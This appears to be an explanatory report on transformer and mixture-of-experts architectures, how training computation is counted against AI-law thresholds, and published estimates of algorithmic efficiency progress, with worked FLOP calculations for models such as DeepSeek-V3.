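# New AI architectures that improve efficiency or capability, and what they mean for AI governance

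## What an AI architecture is and how computation is counted

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them. The architecture determines which calculations the network performs, in what layers, and how one layer feeds the next. Training sets the values of the parameters. Most large language models today use some version of a single architecture, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for machine translation, and researchers have been altering it ever since, often to get the same ability from less computation.

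How computation is counted matters to regulators because several laws define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn compare the thresholds in *Beyond FLOPs*, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the frontier-model laws of California and New York. Legislators treat the count as a sign of capability, but a better architecture changes how capable a model can be at a given count. If a model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on an old design and a new design needs half as much, the developer can train an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

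### How a transformer processes text

Text enters the network as tokens, each about the length of a short word. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network stores a table with one row per token. Each row is a vector, a list of 512 numbers in their basic model. The network adds a second vector to each token's vector, which depends only on the token's position, because the later layers would otherwise have too little information about word order.

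Then comes attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens. Take the sentence "The river burst its bank". Straight from the table, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. To fix this, the network multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of parameters and gets three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of each token by multiplying them number by number and summing, which gives one score per token. A function known as softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The new vector for "bank" is the sum of all the values, each in proportion to its weight, so if "river" scores high, a good deal of "river" ends up in "bank". With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k for the length of a key, the formula is:

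Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer and used a fourth matrix to combine the results. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because later tokens do not exist yet when the model is writing.

The feed-forward part of the layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets every negative number to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. The network adds the output of each part to that part's input, so each part adjusts the vector as it moves through the layers (six in the original, many more today). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Software uses these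 to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

### Parameters, training and inference

Nearly all the parameters are in the matrices just described. If the vectors have width d, attention uses four d × d matrices and the feed-forward part normally uses two d × 4d matrices, which makes about 12d² parameters per layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper on which much of the later accounting is based, uses this count. By this count, a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters.

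In training, the forward pass runs text through the network and compares the probabilities predicted at every position with the actual next token. The size of the error is called the loss. The backward pass then calculates, from the last layer to the first, how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts all the parameters by a small step. Pre-training does this on a very large, general body of text, and post-training continues with chosen examples or rewards. Inference is running the trained model to get output, which needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged.

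FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. Training the same model takes the same number of FLOP on a slow chip as on a fast one.

### The rule: six FLOP per parameter per token

Training a network takes six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies the parameter by a number from the incoming vector and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass calculates how the loss changes with the parameter, which the optimiser uses to update it, and how the loss changes with the incoming number, which is used to calculate the corrections for the layer below. Each of these calculations takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations.

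How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, does the same sum with whole matrices. Passing B tokens through a matrix of P × M parameters takes 2BPM operations forward and twice 2BPM backward, and PM is just the number of parameters in the matrix. Hence the rule of thumb for training compute C, with N active parameters and D training tokens:

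C ≈ 6 × N × D

Two exceptions support this reasoning. The first layer of a network has no layer below it to pass information back to, so its backward pass can take only as much computation as its forward pass, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that when a developer freezes some parameters during training, the developer doesn't need to calculate updates for them, so each requires four FLOP per token instead of six.

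Now take a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two thirds of the EU's threshold, which the same network would reach if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Inference on this model takes 2 × N, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token it reads or writes. Inference would use as much computation as training did after about 45 trillion tokens, which a popular service can process. The legal thresholds don't count computation used for inference.

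A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so it has fewer active parameters than total parameters. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones, meaning those used to process a given token. In a dense model the two numbers are the same.

An investigator who knows the hardware but not the network can instead calculate the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as the usual share in large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or eleven days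 on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The two methods can give very different results. Vaswani and colleagues report 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the larger of their two transformers, a figure consistent with eight chips running for three and a half days at about 9.5 trillion operations per second each. Epoch AI counted the operations in the same network layer by layer and got 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a third of that. Time the chips spent waiting for data probably accounts for part of the gap.

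### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule counts only work that involves parameters, so it leaves out the step in attention that compares queries with keys and sums the values. The computation this step needs per token grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this extra work to the rest as T / 8d, where T is the number of tokens in a training sequence and d is again the width of the vectors. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, T and d are both 4,096, so the ratio is one eighth. The detailed count for that model in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 1.12 times the simple one. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find 4.06 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 by the rule.

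Errors of this size don't matter legally, because the Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30%. According to the same formula, the rule stays within that margin until training sequences reach about 2.4 times the vector width, or about 20,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. For longer sequences, it undercounts by more than 30%. Developers train on such sequences, though usually for a small part of the run.

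The Commission's test for when the rule applies does not exclude cases where attention adds a lot of computation. Kaplan and colleagues justified ignoring this extra computation where the vector width is far greater than one twelfth of the context length. A footnote in the guidelines applies the same condition to the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically any language model will satisfy it. A model with 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained throughout on sequences of a million tokens, would easily pass the footnote's test. Yet by the T / 8d formula, its attention would take about thirty times as much computation as everything the rule counts.

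Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the good ones, also needs more than six FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten for each generated token: the usual six, two for the forward pass that generates the answer, and two for the forward pass in which a reference copy of the model scores it.

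### Architecture and the other sources of efficiency

The first transformer is a fair example of an architectural gain. On a standard English-to-German test, the basic model scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. Google's earlier recurrent system, which processed a sentence one token at a time, scored 24.6 after 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, seven times as much computation. On English to French, the basic model did worse than its rivals, and only the larger transformer beat them. Not every change to a network's layout helps this much. When Kaplan and colleagues varied a transformer's proportions but kept the number of parameters fixed, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Within wide limits, then, changing a transformer's proportions gains little, and a large saving has to come from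 changing its calculations.

Other improvements do not change the architecture. One test is to run the trained parameters through the old network's code. If the output matches the improved system's, the architecture is the same.

Better data, optimisers and post-training pass this test, and they are the easiest to confuse with architecture because they also reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists examples of all three. For data, the example is having a language model reword the training texts, which the commenter says works better than simply repeating them. The optimiser is Muon, which the commenter credits with a factor of about two. The post-training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need the extra "critic" model used in older methods. The factor of two is one commenter's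 estimate, but if it is close to correct, a new optimiser alone could be mistaken for a major advance in architecture.

Lower-precision number formats and faster chips save time and money without changing the FLOP count. The Commission and Epoch AI both count each operation once, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues estimate that computing with 8-bit numbers is about twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip has roughly eight times the peak speed of its older V100.

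Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, leaves some of the computation behind a model uncounted. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If the text stays private, the Commission also asks developers to count the forward passes that generated it, which took another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the teacher is not counted, though much of the student's ability comes from that training.

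The test is hard to apply to BitNet, a transformer whose parameters take up a single bit each. Ordinary code could in principle run them, which suggests that BitNet is a number format. But a one-bit parameter can only keep or flip the sign of the number it is applied to, so the layer does almost no real multiplication. That suggests a new architecture, since the term refers to the calculations in a layer. The classification affects the count. Erben and colleagues note that a multiplication and addition in BitNet use about one thirty-eighth of the energy of the 16-bit version, so they divide the 6 in 6 × N × D by 38 and get 0.16 × N × D. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, against 6.3 × 10^24 under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's figure is more defensible, because BitNet reduces the energy each operation uses but not the number of operations,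 which is what the count is meant to measure.

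## Measuring how much computation a new architecture saves

A FLOP count covers only one model, so to find out how much computation a new architecture saves, researchers also have to train the old one and work out how much more computation it needs to reach the same error. They usually report the result as a single factor, such as 2×, but that factor often depends on how large the test was.

### The procedure

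Researchers first train both architectures at several sizes, because a comparison at one size can't reveal a trend. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was the leading design for language models before 2017. They trained transformers of twelve sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs over a similar range. They used the same web text and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for both. The tokenizer has to be the same because loss is averaged per token, and smaller tokens are easier to predict.

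Both designs then need equal tuning. If only the new design is tuned carefully, part of its measured gain comes from the tuning. The best learning rate, which controls how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, differs between designs and between sizes. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, then fitted a curve that gave the rate for every full run.

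Next, the researchers fit a scaling law to each design. For every amount of compute, they keep the lowest loss that any run reached, and they fit a curve through those points:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. E depends on the text, while A and α depend on the design. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues set E at 1.9 and found exponents of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

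The last step is to choose a loss and read off each curve the compute needed to reach it. If the new design needs C and the old one needs C_old, the compute-equivalent gain is:

G(C) = C_old / C

Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by this gain:

effective compute = G(C) × C

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a design with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it performs like a model of the old design trained with three times as much compute.

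Putting the two scaling laws into the first formula gives the gain at any scale:

G(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

### How a small test can mislead

Suppose a laboratory tests an invented new design at 10^20 FLOP and measures a gain of 2. Suppose also that the new design's exponent is 10% larger than the old one's, say 0.055 against 0.050. The gain then grows with the 0.1 power of compute:

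G(10^25) = 2 × (10^25 / 10^20)^0.1 = 2 × 10^0.5 ≈ 6.3

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have an effective compute of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the test would have understated the gain by a factor of three. A smaller test would understate it even more. The two designs would tie at about 10^17 FLOP, and at 10^15 FLOP the gain would be 0.63, so a team working at that scale would find the new design less efficient and would probably drop it.

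Small-scale measurements can also overstate the gain at larger scales. If the gain shrank with the 0.1 power of compute, a gain of 2 measured at 10^20 FLOP would fall to 0.63 at 10^25, and the new design would need 1.6 times as much compute as the old one. Filtering training text may be a real example, though it is a data improvement rather than an architectural one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply to Gundlach and colleagues, cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

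Testing at full scale would measure the gain directly, but it costs as much as training a frontier model. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 70 hours to perform 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 7 million chip-hours, and training the old design to the same loss would take another 44 million. Researchers therefore extrapolate from smaller runs, and small errors in the exponents become large errors in the gain. If the true exponent of the invented design were within 5% of the measured 0.055, the gain at 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from 3.4 to 12.

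The gain at 10^25 FLOP also depends on whether that figure is the new design's compute or the old design's. The formulas above use the new design's, which gives a gain of 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues use the old design's, which gives 5.3, because the new design needs 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to match an old-design model trained with 10^25, and its gain is lower at that smaller scale. The 5.3 figure is the one that measures how far a new design lowers the compute needed for an existing capability.

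### What a decade of improvements was worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, based on the published results of more than 200 language models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and they set out to find which inventions it came from.

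They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure the effect. For a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalising (rescaling) the vectors before each part of a layer instead of after it. The AdamW optimiser gave 1.67× over SGD, a simpler method. Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave 1.44× over the 2017 method, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

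These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate results for four of the newer components predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured 1.33×. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7× and the experiment gave 7.9×. They suggest that modern components suit one another, so an old component does worse in a modern network than in the network it came from. A developer who reports five separate improvements of 1.5× has therefore not shown a combined gain of 7.6×.

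The researchers then added others' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers, which brought the total at this scale to about 76×, a small fraction of 22,000×. They argue that most of the rest came from scale. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 2017 compute levels, the gain was about 77×.

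The transformer's later refinements behaved differently. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the two as practically the same. This slightly understates the difference, which by the formula above would still multiply the gain by about 1.9 over a million-fold rise in compute.

The second change whose benefit grew with scale was in how developers divide compute between network size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on a bigger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate that, at 2023 compute levels, following the older advice would have taken 3.7 times as much compute for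 the same performance. This gain is not architectural, because the network's calculations stay the same, but it often appears in the same totals as architectural gains.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the pieces come to:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale because the gains in this total multiply. On that scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the progress, and the move from LSTM to transformer alone accounts for 72%. The 22,000× figure is 6.5 times their total. The difference may come from data, tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents.

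These figures are only as reliable as the extrapolation behind them. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the literature, objects to this step. Gundlach and colleagues tested the extrapolation by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the curves set to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two big changes accounted for most of the total gain in every version. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is therefore fairly secure, but the total of 3,360× could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

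To examine what would happen if compute stopped growing, Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the paper to compare the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute actually grew (21,400×) with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP (155×). At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and nearly all of the remaining progress comes from the transformer itself. Forethought also thinks the paper understates the role of scale, because it gives mixture of experts a constant gain of 2×, while two other studies estimated gains of 7× and 20× that were still growing with compute.

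### Estimates of yearly progress

Forecasters and regulators often want to know by what factor the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. This rate is usually called algorithmic progress, though most estimates also include gains from better data. Published estimates range from under 2× to 60×.

The best-known figure, about 3× a year, is the halving time of eight months from Ho and colleagues in 2024. They assumed that each year's improvements act like extra parameters and extra data. A network with N parameters in year Y counts as one with

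N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y_0))

parameters, where Y_0 is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. They treated data in the same way and found the rates that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers pre-training only and ends before developers began to train models to reason at length, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also treats every developer at a given date as equally skilled. In fact the best-funded developers may also have the best methods, and the statistics can't easily tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and a recalculation with updated data gives an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

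Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models and related the score to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

In this formula, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

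The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Across the three generations, the rate ranges from 1× to 50× a year. When k is smaller, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to better methods. The formula also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

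The highest estimate is for what its author calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat a capability falls once some developer has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses data from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, it finds the models that reached the score with the least compute so far and draws a line through them over time. The compute needed falls by 16× a year on the median line and by about 60× on a weighted average. The author's overall view is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

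Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate, while the MIRI post includes them. Including them is better for estimating how soon a capability will spread, since followers will use whatever models they can get.

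But the method is very noisy. The individual lines fall at rates from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop each month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million×, a year. The difference probably has more to do with how much compute went into Grok 4 than with any new method.

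In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew that objection after the author removed both models and got 16× and 44×. Two other objections remain: developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute at inference. The critic still agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the training compute needed to reach one capability level would fall by about 13× over the following year.

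None of these rates isolates architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) comes closest. It took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer text gave a gain of 12× and newer recipes a gain of 3.7×. The recipe gain is only 1.24× a year, and it includes changes to optimisers and training schedules as well as architecture.

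Millidge (2025) had argued for the same conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, while noting that large laboratories had recently begun to adopt bigger architectural changes. A rough check by Epoch AI also supports the conclusion. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two architectures aren't different enough to explain a gain that large.

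Patel and Han give several reasons why their combined rate of 1.57× a year is so low. Their models may be too small to show gains that grow with scale. They held the tokenizer fixed and tested no synthetic data. Many architectural changes made larger training runs possible without saving any FLOP on small ones. Their experiment also covers only pre-training, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year.

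| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none for the yearly rate | Selected inventions, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Leading models on benchmarks, without distilled models |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× (overall view) | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with distilled models |
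| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Public recipes and text, 2019–2025, small models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Author's best guess for all training |

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three sources with estimates of 3× or 4× a year. One measures training compute and another is derived from the falling price of running models, so those two don't confirm each other.

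The catch-up rate is the most relevant figure for estimating how long a training-compute threshold will keep covering a given capability, but it is the wrong figure for the expected gain from a new architecture. The evidence suggests that new architectures bring modest gains in most years and, rarely, a change like the transformer.

### Choices that change the answer

Loss is a smoother measure than benchmark scores and works well when both designs are trained on the same text. When the training text differs, losses are not comparable, which is why Patel and Han used benchmarks. The two measures can rank recipes differently. At 10^19 FLOP, a recipe called NeoX did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on their benchmarks but better on loss.

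The measured gain also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a well-known result from image recognition, a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. An easier target would have made the gain look smaller, because early designs could reach it with only a little more compute than later ones. If the target is hard enough, the old design may never reach it with any amount of compute, and the gain then has no finite value.

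The measured gain from a new architecture depends on how well the baseline is tuned. Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small LSTM with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, because an earlier study had recommended it. The LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. Their scaling exponent for LSTMs implies that this difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the whole gain they measured for the transformer at that scale. They noticed the problem and removed dropout. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might still close part of the gap.

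The choice of reference design can determine whether there is any progress to report. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers each trained with more compute than the last, the gain over the LSTM grows by 63% a year. The same series shows no growth when compared with an ordinary dense transformer, assuming a constant gain of 2×. A claimed gain therefore means little unless the developer names the reference, and for a new architecture the sensible reference is the best design already in use.

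**Data gains.** Isolating the gain from architecture requires training both designs on the same text. Comparing last year's model with this year's doesn't isolate it, because developers usually change both the architecture and the text. Measuring the two gains separately and multiplying them is also unreliable. In Patel and Han's experiment, the product would be about 44×, but the newest recipe and the newest text together gave only about 15× over the six years.

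Savings in FLOP and savings in running time can differ. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to run attention on a chip, saves time but leaves the number of FLOP unchanged. Conversely, suppose a new design needs half the FLOP but runs the chips at 20% of their peak speed, where the old design reached 40%. It would take just as long to run, so the developer would pay for the same number of chip-hours, but the model would count half as much against a compute threshold.

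Even the FLOP gain depends on how researchers count operations. Patel and Han used 6 × N × D, which leaves out the step in attention that compares queries with keys, so their count would miss any computation a new architecture saved there. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a profiler, software that records the operations a model actually performs.

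## Designs that use only part of the network for each token

In a dense transformer, doubling the parameters doubles the computation per token. A mixture of experts avoids this by replacing the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, known as experts, and running only a few of them for each token. Researchers had built a recurrent network of 137 billion parameters this way by 2017, according to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025). The design is now standard for large open-weight models. Because of it, two models with the same number of parameters and the same training text can differ more than tenfold in training compute.

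### How a token reaches its experts

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, of which each token uses eight. A router picks the eight. It holds one learned vector per expert, multiplies it number by number with the token's vector u, sums the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The layer takes the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their total, which gives weights that add up to one. Each selected expert processes u. The layer then adds together the weighted outputs, the shared expert's output and u itself:

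y = u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ Fᵢ(u), with gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here F is the calculation an expert performs, s is a score, g is a weight, and both sums run over the selected experts. If a layer selected only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. Each of the 58 layers of this kind has its own router, so a token can go to a different set of experts in each one.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and score higher still, while the others learn little. The chips that hold the popular experts also become a bottleneck. Developers used to correct this imbalance by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a number, called a bias, to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly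 lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the layer selects, and the weights applied to their outputs still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Earlier designs had fewer and larger experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains the change to smaller, fine-grained ones. The developer cuts each expert into m equal parts and has each token use m times as many, which allows many more combinations of experts for the same computation. A layer that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is cut into four, the layer selects 8 of 64 and has 4.4 billion. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a small model with fine-grained experts and one shared expert did about as well as an older design with 1.5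 times the expert parameters and computation.

Experts can also be too small. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study at the Chinese company Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the experts while holding computation constant. As the experts shrank, the loss first fell and then rose. Loss was lowest when an expert's inner width was between a sixth and a quarter of the width of the token's vector. DeepSeek-V3's experts are somewhat larger, with an inner width of 2,048 and a token vector width of 7,168. The best size was larger when the router balanced the load poorly. The researchers also found that a single shared expert works best in large training runs.

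### What the design costs in memory and communication

The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token may need them. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. A layer's 257 experts have 11.3 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only nine experts, which have 0.4 billion. With attention, three dense layers and the vocabulary tables, the whole network has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 37 billion. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that the network takes up about 1,250 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That would fill sixteen H100 chips, while a dense network of 37 billion parameters would fit on one. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, which treats both memory and computation as limits, nonetheless concludes that a mixture of experts can make better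 use of a fixed amount of memory than a dense network.

Communication between chips is the other burden. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so a token's vector had to travel to the chips that held its experts, and the results had to travel back. Links between machines are slower than links within them, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Communication still took about as long as computation, so the software processed one batch of text while the vectors of another were in transit, to avoid losing half the time. A FLOP count doesn't include these burdens.

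### DeepSeek-V3's training compute and cost

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only active parameters count in the 6 × N × D rule, so pre-training took:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. A dense network with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, six times the threshold.

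The hardware records support the lower figure. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each chip would have needed to average about 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is within Epoch AI's usual range. DeepSeek ran much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which have twice the peak speed, so the true share of peak speed was lower.

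DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours cover pre-training, extending the length of text the model can handle (119,000 hours) and post-training (5,000). They exclude earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek stated this, but much of the public reaction ignored it, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that sceptics also listed salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs among the missing costs. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with the method already worked out, but it greatly understates what DeepSeek spent to develop the model.

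### How much computation the design saves

The dense network in the comparison above needs 18 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, but the compute-equivalent gain is probably smaller, because it compares models of equal quality. A dense network with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than DeepSeek-V3, since every token would pass through all of its parameters, so a dense model that was only as good would be smaller and need less computation to train. Tian and colleagues give the example of an earlier DeepSeek model, which had 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion active. The ratio of total to active parameters was nearly 6, but the model performed about as well as a dense one with 7 billion parameters, so the saving in computation was only 2.5×.

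To measure the saving systematically, Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They held the computation per token constant and added more and more experts for the router to choose from. The loss kept falling, down to the lowest active share they tested, 0.8% of the experts. The saving also grew with training compute. Their fitted formula, with a negligible term left out, is:

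gain = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.0167 g² − 0.117 g)

A is the share of experts that are active, C is the training compute, and g is the base-2 logarithm of twice the vector width divided by the expert width. The paper doesn't state the bases of its logarithms, but these bases reproduce its published results. For a design with 3.1% of its experts active and experts a sixth as wide as the vector, the formula gives a gain of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22 FLOP.

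Ant Group then tested the prediction by training a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with a seventh of the computation, although only about a twentieth of its parameters were active for each token. This is better evidence than the fitted curve alone, because these runs used far more compute than those the curve was fitted to. But it is still one comparison, run by a company that planned to use the design.

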